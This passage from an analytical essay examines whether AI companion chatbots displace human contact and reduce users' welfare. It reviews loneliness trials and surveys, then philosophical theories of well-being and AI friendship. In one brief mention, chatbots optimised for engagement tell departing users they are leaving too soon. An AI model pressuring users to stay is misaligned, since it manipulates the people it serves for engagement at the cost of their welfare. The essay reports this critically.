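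Their 18 interviews contain more detail about relationships, including clear cases of both displacement and rehearsal for human conversation. One young woman, who was married or had a partner, no longer saw the need for a circle of friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put human connection first, but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting. A widowed man, whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, chose the fictional chatbot character most like her and tried out what he wanted to say, which helped him get his thoughts in order.

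Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, told HIIT that companions raise "the perceived cost of human relationships", and that over time people stop reaching out. The young woman's account fits that description well. But a sample of 18 people, recruited largely from companion forums, can't show how common her experience is, and the Reddit data don't measure whether users reach out to friends offline.

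Other people's disapproval may also contribute to isolation. One interviewee had tried to introduce chatbots to others and said that most reacted badly, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that such stigma may lead users to reach out less. A user who avoids friends for that reason has lost contact because of the companion, even if the user doesn't prefer the chatbot to them.

### The contact a person would otherwise have had

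Counting a user's current contacts can't establish that an AI companion has displaced human relationships. The baseline problem is that the user's life must be compared with the one they would have led without the companion, which nobody can observe.

Suppose the widower spends two hours a week with friends and family, but would spend five if he had no chatbot. He has lost three hours of company. A housebound woman who uses the same chatbot just as much also gets two hours of company a week, all of it from a carer, and would get the same two hours without the chatbot. She has lost nothing, yet both would give the same answers in a survey. A nightly limit might lead him to call friends or family, while she might just watch television. One of the Aalto interviewees had a similar problem when a chatbot suggested looking for more people to talk to, "but then there was no one with me".

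Displacement is most plausible for users who already have human relationships. That includes most young users, judging by the Gallup study, in which nearly all respondents had a strong in-person friendship. Displacement is least plausible for very isolated users, who are often the ones people worry about most.

The amount of contact a person would have without a chatbot can also change with time. Four months after his wife's death, the widower might see few people with or without the chatbot, but by next year he might have joined a choir. If the chatbot keeps him just comfortable enough that he never joins, it displaces friendships he hasn't made yet, and comparing his contact before and after he started using it would not reveal that loss. Without the chatbot, the housebound woman might likewise have grown lonely enough to try a telephone befriending service.

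Isolated people might have made friends if they had no chatbot, which is a good reason not to assume they have nothing to lose. But displacement is also easy to allege, because one can always imagine friends somebody would have made. Anyone who makes this argument needs evidence that isolated people tend to find company when they have no chatbot.

Contact can get worse without getting rarer, too. If the widower visits his sister every Sunday but spends lunch looking at his phone, the hours stay the same and both of them lose something. (Her loss is a separate matter from his own welfare.)

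### What would settle it

Yuan and colleagues consider it neither practical nor ethical to randomly assign people to use a companion or go without. Asking existing users to take a break is easier to defend, and researchers have already tried this with AI in general. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to give up AI for either 14 days or one day. Those who gave it up for 14 days became less lonely and had more social interactions than those who gave it up for one day. Their time spent socialising also rose more, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

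This is the best experimental evidence that AI use displaces human contact, but it isn't specifically about AI companions. Someone who can't ask ChatGPT to fix a spreadsheet may ask a colleague instead. AI may well have been displacing such exchanges, but they have little to do with friendship or dependency.

A better test of step 2 would recruit people who already use AI companions heavily, including some who are emotionally dependent on them. Researchers would record their contact with other people for a month, counting calls as well as visits. They would then randomly assign half to cut their companion use sharply for six months, though they could still use AI for work. Brief daily surveys and phone records would measure contact more reliably than asking people to remember a typical week. The trial would need about 1,100 people to finish to have a good chance of detecting a difference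 of 0.17 standard deviations.

If companions displace human contact, people who cut down on using them should start seeing more of others. If people use companions to compensate for a lack of contact, or if a common cause explains both the use and the isolation, their contact should stay about the same. If people use companions to rehearse for human contact, it might fall. Distress at losing the companion could distort the results in the first few weeks, which is one reason to run the trial for months. A separate trial could offer companions to lonely people without one, with half of them waiting a year. It would test whether those who wait make more friends than those who don't.

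The researchers would also need to report results separately for people with many social ties and people with few. If contact rose only among those who had friends to ring, step 2 would hold for the widower but not the housebound woman, and imposing the same limit on both would take something from her without increasing her contact with other people.

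## Whether companionship helps people feel better, now and later

Step 3 of the argument holds that displacement eventually reduces the user's welfare by more than the companionship adds. Researchers can check part of this by asking people about their loneliness and mood a few minutes after a chat or a year later. A single conversation with a companion usually makes people feel less lonely. But most studies that follow people for weeks or months find that the benefit disappears, and some find that people end up slightly lonelier.

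### Fifteen minutes of company

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence of a benefit in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They randomly assigned online participants to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, texting a stranger, watching YouTube, or doing nothing, with no devices or pets. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

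Loneliness fell by about 7 points among people who chatted with Jessie and among those who texted a stranger. It fell by 3 points among those who watched YouTube and rose by 5 among those who did nothing. Among the 32 people in another group who believed Jessie was human, it fell by 10 points. The 7-point fall is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which most psychologists would call small.

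The chatbot therefore beat doing nothing by about 12 points, but 5 of those points arose because the people who did nothing got lonelier. YouTube is a more realistic alternative, since few lonely people spend a spare 15 minutes sitting in silence with their phone off. Based on the published figures, the chatbot's 4-point advantage over YouTube could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12). Only 46 people texted a stranger, so the true difference between stranger and chatbot could be nearly 7 points in either direction.

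A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, gives a better idea of why the chatbot helped. De Freitas and colleagues built three chatbots on GPT-4 with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and 2.1 points with a formal, unemotional assistant. It didn't fall with a chatbot that would help only with arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar.

The researchers also asked whether people felt heard, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The companion scored 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the restricted chatbot 12. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through a third factor, feeling heard explained more of the relief than the chatbot's conversational skill did. This is plausible, but people rated how heard they felt after the chat, along with their loneliness, so someone whose mood had just improved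 might have given the chatbot higher marks for everything.

### Does the relief last until tomorrow?

De Freitas and colleagues then had 314 people talk to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only filled in a short daily survey. Those with the companion felt less lonely after their session every day, by about 6 points on average. (People asked to imagine such a week predicted a fall of about 4 points, so they don't seem to overrate the immediate comfort.)

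The relief doesn't seem to have built up from day to day. People in the companion group had an average loneliness score of 36.6 before their daily chat, while the survey-only group scored 37, 35 and 33 on days 2, 3 and 5. So the companion users came back each day about as lonely as people who had no companion. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups over the week, which the researchers attribute to the repeated check-ins.

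*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) makes a more modest claim than its earlier working paper. The working paper's abstract states that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", whereas the published version states that it provides "momentary reductions in loneliness after use" during that week.

People who choose a companion for themselves often report relief too. De Freitas and colleagues collected 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika and found that nearly a fifth mentioned loneliness. Those reviews averaged 4.7 stars, against 4.0 for the rest. However, people who quit disappointed after a month may never have written a review. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves.

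### Two weeks of texting

*Is a random human peer better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on whether daily comfort reduces loneliness over time. The researchers recruited 296 students in their first semester at the University of British Columbia. Every day for two weeks, some students texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, others texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about what they had done. The researchers designed Sam to act as an ideal supportive friend that listened, validated feelings and remembered earlier conversations.

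Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that, in a sample of about 300, loneliness fell by about 9% in that group, and by about 2% both among students who used the chatbot and among those who wrote a daily sentence.

UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* says students reported less negative mood after chatting with the chatbot Sam than after journaling. But Li told Hepburn in the interview *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that positive mood and perceived isolation improved only among those texting a person. Li compared the chatbot to a painkiller, which eases the symptom temporarily without treating the cause.

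Feeling heard doesn't seem to fully explain these results. Sam's messages showed more empathy than the human partners' did, so if receiving empathy were enough, Sam should have helped more. The researchers suspect that people also need to give support, though they haven't tested this explanation. They did find that students expressed less empathy to Sam than to each other. A simpler possible explanation is that some students paired with a person were making a friend. After the study, 33% of the human pairs kept chatting, compared with 14% of the students who had Sam, and about a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details.

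That may also explain why a stranger was no better than a chatbot in De Freitas's experiment but much better in this one. Contact with De Freitas's strangers ended after 15 minutes, whereas the stranger here was a fellow student, who would still be around the next week and might invite you to something.

The trial has some limits. The human pairs met briefly in person before texting, and most students weren't very lonely to begin with, as Petrova (2026) points out in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*. With around 100 people per group, the researchers could also have missed a benefit smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so the chatbot may have helped a little more than the daily sentence did.

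### A month of personal conversations

A much larger French trial found that people felt worse after a month. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. The other half carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts the sample at 12,365 adults.

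The people assigned to talk to AI ended the month lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group. They also ate more dinners alone and, as Osmonbekov reports, spent less time in person with friends and family. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant, more so on average than the control group did. This is close to what step 3 describes, where people enjoy the conversations but feel worse about their lives. The trial is also more direct evidence of displacement than the one in which people gave up AI altogether, because its assigned conversations were personal.

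The trial's effects may have been small. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) calculated in their registration for *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* that they could reliably detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, which is far too small for most people to notice in themselves. Smaller trials, such as Guingrich and Graziano's three-week comparison of Replika with word games, could easily miss an effect of that size.

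A bigger problem is that the control group had no comparable task. People who have to discuss their personal lives every day may dwell on their problems, whether they use a chatbot or a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might prolong rumination in some cases and leave people less inclined to go out. If so, the daily assignment might be partly responsible. A third group, writing about personal matters for the same 28 days, would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the assignment. The participants also hadn't sought out a companion.

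*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* offers some support for the French result from the opposite direction. People who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely, and the drop was still present two weeks after they resumed using it. But 84% of those participants used AI mostly for productivity.

Other month-long results look better for chatbots. In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 176 South Korean students talked for four weeks to Luda Lee, a chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student. Loneliness fell by about 6% and social anxiety by about 8%, and students who disclosed more to the chatbot ended up less lonely. ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026) reports reductions of 15% and 18% for what appears to be the same study,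 but these figures don't match the averages in Kim and colleagues' table.

Even the 6% is hard to credit to Luda, because this study, like the MIT and OpenAI trial, had no group without a chatbot. The students started out lonelier than is typical for Korean students, so they might have improved anyway. In De Freitas's experiment, people who only answered a daily survey also became less lonely within a week. The Korean students' negative feelings fell, but so did their positive ones.

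### A year of ordinary use

Few trials could keep people on an assigned chatbot for a year, so the longest-running evidence comes from observing people who choose for themselves whether to use one. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. They asked how often people had used chatbots socially, which included seeking companionship and asking for advice on life decisions. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one of the four surveys, which were four months apart, and 979 answered all four. In each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot socially.

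Folk and Dunn used a within-person lagged analysis. Instead of comparing the widower with his sister, this compares the widower with himself. Suppose that in March he uses the chatbot more than he usually does. The analysis tests whether he is then lonelier in July than he usually is, after allowing for how lonely he already was in March. In simplified form:

July loneliness = a × March loneliness + b × March chatbot use + other influences

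Each quantity is the difference from the person's own average over the year. If b is positive, people tend to feel lonelier than usual a few months after using the chatbot more than usual. A second equation swaps the two variables to test whether loneliness in March predicts chatbot use in July.

This method controls for anything constant about the widower, such as shyness or living a long way from his family. It doesn't control for things that change. If his eyesight begins to fail in February, he may chat more in March because he can't drive, and be lonelier by July because friends have got used to not seeing him. The chatbot would then look responsible for his loneliness. Folk and Dunn did ask about some major events, such as moves and break-ups, but no survey could cover every change.

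The researchers measured loneliness in two ways. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who felt more isolated used chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more felt more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected.

So the finding that matters most for step 3 appeared on only one of the two measures. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection, the broader measure, is closer to a stable self-image, which a few months of chatbot use wouldn't be expected to change. That may be right, but Hedrih reports that this measure fell in the months after a break-up. If chatbot use damages people's general sense of connection, it probably does much less damage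 than losing a partner does.

Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns instead of testing a prediction fixed in advance. Researchers who can choose among several measures and statistical models are more likely to find a link by chance. Folk also told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions, and warned against calling the result a spiral. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for a year and found that intensive use went with slightly lower well-being, which is similarly weak evidence in the same direction.

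### People with little other company

Most of these participants were not very isolated, and first-year students can easily find company. Dunn told UBC Psychology that companions might be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. There is some evidence for this. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely Chinese college students in which Replika reduced loneliness at one, three and five months. This study is the main exception to the pattern of benefits fading within weeks, and its participants started out lonelier than the Canadian students, so they had more room to improve.

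Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot programme in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. A pilot like this can't show how much of the improvement came from the chatbot and how much from the attention people received by taking part. Nancy Berlinger, a bioethicist at the Hastings Center, told Fortune that a chatbot won't replace the richness of relationships, "but it's not nothing".

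A regular phone call would be a good comparison for the housebound woman. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme that reduced loneliness by having trained callers ring people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week. A trial that offered housebound people such calls, a companion chatbot or their usual care would be more informative about her than another study of students. Until someone runs that trial, neither the French result nor the Canadian one is a good reason to tell her that the chatbot is making her lonelier.

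### Compared with what?

How well companion chatbots seem to work depends heavily on what they are compared with. In the Canadian trial, Sam did worse than a fellow student at reducing loneliness, and about as well as writing one sentence a day. Sam did better than the daily sentence at easing negative mood. A company and a critic could therefore both quote the trial accurately to support opposite conclusions.

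As with displacement, the right comparison is with what a particular user would otherwise do. The widower is probably losing out if he would otherwise ring his sister, but the chatbot may make his evening slightly better if he would otherwise watch television. The Canadian students had a peer to text because the researchers supplied one, whereas a nightly limit on the widower's chatbot wouldn't give him anyone to talk to.

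Survey results also depend on when people are asked. If the widower feels less lonely for an hour every night but wakes up just as lonely, a survey at the end of the year will show no benefit, even though he had 365 easier hours. A survey after each chat would record those hours but miss any slow decline in the rest of his week. Researchers would have to ask people how they felt at random moments of the day, over many months, to measure experienced welfare properly. None of the studies below did that.

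| Time span | Study | Compared with | Felt result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | De Freitas and colleagues | Doing nothing | Clearly less lonely, partly because doing nothing made people lonelier |
| 15 minutes | De Freitas and colleagues | Watching YouTube | Slightly less lonely, but possibly by chance |
| 15 minutes | De Freitas and colleagues | Texting a stranger | About the same |
| 15 minutes | De Freitas and colleagues | An unemotional AI assistant | Less lonely |
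| 1 week | De Freitas and colleagues | A daily survey | Less lonely after each chat, with little sign of a lasting effect |
| 2 weeks | Li and colleagues | Writing a sentence a day | No less lonely, but less negative mood |
| 2 weeks | Li and colleagues | Texting a fellow student | Only those texting a student became less lonely |
| 3 weeks | Guingrich and Graziano | Word games | No difference in loneliness |
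| 4 weeks | Kim and colleagues | No comparison group | About 6% less lonely; both negative and positive feelings fell |
| 4 weeks | Fréget and colleagues | Carrying on as usual | Lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed |
| 5 months | Hedrih | Students without the chatbot | Less lonely, among severely lonely students |
| 1 year | Folk and Dunn | The same people at other times | Slightly more emotionally isolated, with no significant change in social connection |

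## If users feel better, can they be worse off?

Suppose ten years have passed. The widower still talks to the chatbot every night, his sister has moved abroad, and he has no human friends. But he sleeps well, laughs most days and rates his life at eight out of ten. Without the chatbot he would have rated it at six. He knows that he is talking to software. Step 3 of the argument requires that displacement has reduced his welfare by more than the companionship has raised it, and it is hard to see how it has.

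The objection from experienced welfare holds that if a user is happier with the companion than without it, and stays happier, a restriction has no harm to prevent. A nightly limit would take away something he enjoys in exchange for something he doesn't miss. Critics of AI companions cite loneliness and mood scores when the results are bad, so they need a good reason to set aside good results.

Many people believe that something can't help or hurt them unless it affects their experiences. Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, calls this the experience requirement and defends it with an argument about death. If fame could benefit people without affecting their experiences, it should also be able to benefit them after they die. But Van Gogh's enormous posthumous success doesn't seem to have made his life any less unfortunate. Bramble concludes that something can benefit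 a person only by affecting their experiences.

The argument works better for fame than for friendship. Bramble asks why it should matter whether a person is still alive, if the benefit doesn't depend on experience. For friendship this is easy to answer, because a dead man can't maintain a friendship. So someone could hold that a friend's loyalty benefits the widower even when he doesn't notice it, but only while he is alive.

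Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on what welfare is. In 1984, Derek Parfit sorted the answers into three families: hedonism, desire satisfaction and objective lists. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* calls that division "now-standard" but argues for a different one.

### Hedonism

Hedonism about welfare is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that its pleasure outweighs its pain. In the simplest version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes to Jeremy Bentham, the value of a pleasure depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. By that measure the widower is better off, because he has had ten years of more pleasant evenings. His lack of friends makes him worse off only if it makes him feel worse.

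But a hedonist has to count every feeling in the widower's whole life and compare the total with the life he would otherwise have had, so a hedonist can still support restriction. Participants in the French trial enjoyed their AI conversations but felt worse after a month. If that pattern held for years, a strict hedonist would want to prevent it, without claiming that real friends have any value beyond the feelings they produce. Two hedonists can disagree about restriction just because they expect the widower's seventies to go differently, and a long enough study could show which of them was right.

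It also matters whether he is right about how he feels. Bramble quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron on living with a whining refrigerator. You stop noticing the noise, and only when the compressor cuts out do you realise that you have a headache. Someone could be lonely in the same way, so a user's saying he is content is weaker evidence that he is. But critics should use this argument sparingly, because they could claim that anyone is miserable without noticing it. Good evidence would be, for example, that users who had said they were content gave up their companions for a few months and were surprised to feel better.

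Bramble's own version of hedonism is less favourable to the widower than Bentham's. On this version, a pleasure that repeats an earlier one adds nothing in itself to a person's lifetime welfare, though it may relax them or keep them going until the next new one. Friends are a good source of new pleasures, because getting to know each person feels different and friendships change as they deepen. If the widower's three-thousandth evening with the chatbot feels just like his three-hundredth, it adds nothing directly to his welfare. That seems too harsh, since a man who has enjoyed the same breakfast every morning for ten years has surely got something out of the last nine. Repeated pleasures more plausibly count for less rather than nothing, in which case a user whose conversations vary is doing better than one who has the same soothing exchange every night.

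John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are better than others by their nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows the appeal of this view by imagining a soul who must choose between eighty fulfilling years as a human and life as an oyster, with only faint pleasures but for as long as the soul likes. Many people would choose the human life however long the oyster's was. If the pleasures of human friendship are of a higher kind, the widower might be missing better pleasures despite his eight out of ten. But critics have long replied that Mill's view abandons hedonism, because it relies on something other than pleasantness to make some pleasures better.

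### Desire satisfaction

On desire theories, the best thing for a person is whatever would best fulfil their desires over their whole life. Most of these desires are about the world, so people can be wrong about whether they have got what they wanted. If the widower wants a pleasant conversation in the evenings, he has one, but if he wants somebody to care whether he lives or dies, he probably doesn't have that, however he feels.

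On a desire theory, whether a user is worse off depends on what he wants, or would want on reflection. A user who really has no desire for friends loses nothing by not having them. Some people find this hard to accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that desire theories similarly imply that the minority of people who would like to spend their lives in a simulation would be better off inside it.

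Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, ties the attitudes that matter for well-being more closely to pleasure. On this view, if a person is disposed to take pleasure in something, that thing is itself good for them, over and above the pleasure. Pallies imagines a novice violinist at a party who would love to have everyone listening, but who concentrates so hard on playing that she never learns whether anyone was. If they were listening, her life contains one more good thing, although it feels the same to her either way.

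This suggests asking what exactly a user is enjoying. If the widower enjoys the chatbot's jokes, what he enjoys is real, because a joke is still a joke when software produces it. If he enjoys the thought that "she" has been looking forward to their talk all day, he is enjoying something that didn't happen. Fred Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism, which Pallies discusses, gives a similar result by counting pleasures in real things for more than pleasures in unreal ones. Most users probably get both kinds of pleasure in a single evening. On either theory, pleasure in a companion's professions of love is more suspect than pleasure in its wit or its availability at midnight.

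### Objective lists

According to objective list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. These usually include friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure. The widower lacks human friends, so his life is going worse in one important respect than it might, but he has also gained a good deal of pleasure. To conclude that he is worse off overall, we would also have to judge how much friendship is worth compared with ten years of contentment.

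Whether users are worse off also depends on whether the chatbot replaces friendships they would otherwise have had. If the housebound woman would have had no friends either way, even someone who ranks friendship above every other good can't blame the chatbot for her lack of them.

The standard objection to such lists is that they can alienate people from their own good, for example by counting friendship as good for a man who cares nothing for it. Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Bramble does not support objective lists but still rejects this objection, using the story of Disgruntled Dick, a retired colonel who thinks love is for the weak. When his long-lost daughter gets in touch, Dick starts to feel close to her and sincerely wishes he didn't, yet growing close to her might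 still be the best thing that ever happened to him.

The story is a good reason to think that people can be wrong about what would benefit them. But Dick does feel the closeness. If he had sat through his daughter's visits feeling nothing, it would be much less clear that they had done him any good. So his case supports the claim that the widower would come to enjoy company if he had some, but it gives little support to the claim that company would be good for the widower even if he never enjoyed it.

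### Would you plug in?

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the most famous argument that feelings aren't all that matters. In the 1974 version, you float in a tank while neuropsychologists stimulate your brain to give you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. You choose them two years at a time, and once inside you believe that everything is really happening. In a 1989 version, you can plug in for life, and the experiences include loving someone who loves you back. Nozick expected people to refuse. If only feelings mattered, they would be turning down the best life available, so something else seems to matter too.

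Most people do refuse; the Internet Encyclopedia reports that 84% did so in one survey and 71% in another. But they may have bad reasons. Weijers argues in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, best explains their refusal. De Brigard (2025) agrees in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that this bias may affect people's answers, and adds that risk aversion may too.

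In a 2010 study, De Brigard reversed the question by asking participants to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and to choose whether to leave. If people care about reality for its own sake, most should want to leave. According to Vlad's *Re-examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions*, 46% wanted to stay when told nothing about their real lives, and 59% when told that real life was nothing like the one they knew. Half wanted to stay even when told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

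These results damage Nozick's argument, though perhaps less than they first appear to. The Internet Encyclopedia highlights that only 13% chose reality, but that figure comes from a version in which the real person is in a maximum-security prison, and preferring to stay out of prison isn't a bias. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, notes that only 24 people answered that version. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's scenarios treat relationships differently from Nozick's, which may exaggerate the bias.

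Weijers tried to design a fairer test. Students advised a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and had most of his enjoyable experiences there, and 55% thought he should choose the machine. Weijers concluded that the result is not strong evidence for or against theories on which only mental states matter. That seems right. Nozick's case doesn't refute those theories as decisively as textbooks used to claim, but a near-even split doesn't show that they are true.

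Bramble replies instead that a hedonist could refuse the machine too. People who don't really love you tend to get things slightly wrong. They are too patient or not patient enough, or they miss the moment when you needed cheering up. Over the years you miss out on some of the best pleasures, possibly without realising it. In Bramble's words, "the pleasures of love require love". The Internet Encyclopedia objects that this argument ignores Nozick's stipulation that the machine works perfectly, and that it relies on how primitive AI was in the mid-2010s.

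That is a fair objection to the thought experiment, but no such stipulation applies to real companions. Researchers could find out whether a chatbot can give someone the pleasures of being loved over many years. So far the evidence is mixed. The chatbot Sam's empathetic messages count against Bramble, but Sam's failure to reduce loneliness counts in Bramble's favour, as does the fading sense of being understood in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Neither study lasted long enough to show much about what would happen over a decade.

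### A user who knows it is software

The widower's situation differs in important ways from Nozick's thought experiment. He has no false beliefs about what he is talking to, spends 22 hours a day outside the "machine", and can leave whenever he likes. In some respects he is closer to someone in a variation of the experiment who takes an experience pill, a drug that lifts your mood without changing what you perceive. The Internet Encyclopedia reports that 53% of people would take the pill, while 29% would enter the machine.

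Vlad thinks the gentler version of Nozick's tank is more dangerous. Nobody drifts into the original, because the choice is so stark. But if people could try an hour or two, remember their real lives throughout and go home afterwards, many would. Real life might then begin to seem dull by comparison, and they might start to neglect their friends and end up lonelier, which would give them another reason to go back. Vlad offers no data for this prediction about displacement, but it is a useful correction to the surveys, which are about a single irreversible decision of a kind that no companion user ever makes.

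A second thought experiment, Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, is closer to ordinary life. The man is happy because he thinks his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In fact they all despise him and hide it for their own reasons. His life feels exactly like that of a man who really is loved and respected, but most people think it is a worse life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements are distorting this comparison, because the man whose success is real also does more for the world. Bramble doubts that any family could keep up the pretence for years without making the man's experiences worse.

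Suppose the intuition is sound. The businessman is unfortunate in two ways, because people are deceiving him and nobody loves him. The widower isn't deceived, but the example may still apply to him. Imagine a third man who has hired actors to play his family. He knows they are actors and thoroughly enjoys their company at dinner. But he still seems to lack something that a man with a loving family has, and knowing that he lacks it doesn't give it to him.

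Knowing that the companion is software therefore removes only one of the two complaints, and how fully it does so depends on how firmly the user holds on to that knowledge.

Thought experiments like these are also least informative about the most isolated people. Bramble observes that people often say they would enter the machine if they had no loved ones or faced a life in solitary confinement. People seem to be put off by leaving everyone else behind. The housebound woman has hardly anyone to leave, so the common reluctance to enter the machine is a poor guide to what would be good for her.

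### Whether an AI companion can be a friend

If an AI companion could be a friend, the widower wouldn't lack friendship. Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue in *With Friends Like These* that it can't be one, mainly because you can't sensibly care about the software. They also accept the point most sceptics make, that the software doesn't care about you.

Friends want each other to flourish for the other's own sake. Lott and Hasselberger think this makes sense only if the other party has a good of its own, and they compare a camel with a car. Things can be good or bad for both. But a car is in good condition when it is fit for what people want from it, whereas a camel's body works to keep the camel alive and healthy, whatever anyone wants from camels. We would be baffled by a man who kept his car in perfect order for the car's own sake, with no interest in driving it or in its beauty or history.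 They argue that a chatbot, like the car, has no good of its own.

A user might reply that he cares about the character, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger answer that a company designed the character, like the software, to serve people. They imagine Lamentbot, a chatbot that plays someone in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made the character cheerful, the product would be broken, and no one would have recovered from despair.

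Weijers and Munn (2022), in *Human-AI friendship*, reach the opposite conclusion using a less demanding definition of friendship, which requires only mutual positive intentions and interactions that are mostly rewarding. They deliberately leave out feelings because requiring them would exclude people with depersonalisation disorder, who may know that they value their families without being able to feel it. They argue that an AI system can have a person's good among its goals and that positive ratings from its user can function as rewards. They conclude that many Replika users already have a real friend.

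Weijers and Munn make a good case that friendship doesn't require warm feelings, but this leaves Lott and Hasselberger's argument standing. Someone with depersonalisation disorder still has a good of their own for a friend to care about. The two pairs really disagree about whether anyone can value a mere thing for its own sake. Weijers and Munn think people already do, and give the examples of rivers and lovingly restored cars. With the car, at least, it is more natural to say that the restorer values the beauty or the workmanship. (If some AI systems turned out to have welfare, as a few philosophers think possible, the comparison with cars would fail.)

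Even the permissive definition excludes some companions. Weijers and Munn say that a con artist who is delightful for months in order to rob you was never your friend, because his intentions were bad. A chatbot optimised to keep people talking, like those that told departing users they were leaving too soon, looks similar. Weijers and Munn also infer that users find Replika rewarding from their continued use of it. That inference is shaky, because people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, as some did in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

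Even if Lott and Hasselberger are right and the widower has no friend, he may still have something worth having. They accept that companions can benefit some people. Aristotle recognised lesser friendships based on usefulness or pleasure, and Weijers and Munn assume people can have these with AI. If AI companionship is a lesser good than full friendship, its effect on a person's welfare depends on how much of that friendship it replaces.

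Some rough arithmetic shows how this works. The widower talks to the chatbot for 14 hours a week. Say that without it he would spend three of those hours with other people and 11 watching television. Let *p* be the value to him of an hour with people and *c* the value of an hour with the chatbot, both measured by how much better they are than television. The chatbot leaves him worse off if

3*p* > 14*c*

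so an hour with people has to be worth nearly five times as much as an hour with the chatbot. That is believable for an hour with his sister, and much less so for an hour of small talk with a neighbour. The housebound woman has lost no company, so for her any positive value of *c* is a gain.

The sum counts only the hours friends spend together. But a friend who would drive you to hospital at three in the morning is worth having even in weeks when you don't see them. Including that value would raise *p* for close friends, and so make displacement look worse for people who have them.

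Lott and Hasselberger also think companions may do another kind of harm. People flourish by loving others as well as by being loved, and a chatbot doesn't need anyone's patience or sacrifice. They worry that a relationship that requires nothing of the user will encourage self-absorption. The Canadian students did express less empathy to Sam than to each other, but that doesn't establish a weakened capacity for love, and Lott and Hasselberger give no evidence that anyone has suffered one. They even call a technological fix for loneliness a conceptual confusion, because they think only real friendship can solve it. That conclusion is hasty, since a tool may make someone feel less lonely for an evening without being a friend.

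### Contentment with little

After ten years, the widower says he doesn't want friends. Perhaps he stopped wanting them because he gave up hope of having any. Philosophers call a preference adaptive when a person has adjusted it to poor options in a way that makes it an unreliable guide, often to what is good for them.

Jon Elster's model for this was the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Begon explains in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* that Elster objects to how the preference forms. It changes without the fox noticing, and he misunderstands why he no longer wants the grapes. A fox who admitted that he couldn't reach them, and deliberately learned to like something within reach, would be planning sensibly. The housebound woman may be doing the same. She knows she can't get to the pub, and she has put some effort into making the chatbot good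 company.

Martha Nussbaum objects that Elster's test casts doubt on too many preferences, because few of anyone's preferences are that rational. Serene Khader similarly objects that it casts doubt on preferences that are not the public's concern. The test also misses people it should identify. Amartya Sen wrote about beggars and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies, and many of them know exactly how bad their situation is. Nussbaum and Khader therefore also look at what a person has settled for. Nussbaum compares it with a list of capabilities required for a decent life, including relationships with other people. Khader asks whether the preference conflicts with basic flourishing, and whether it would probably change if conditions improved.

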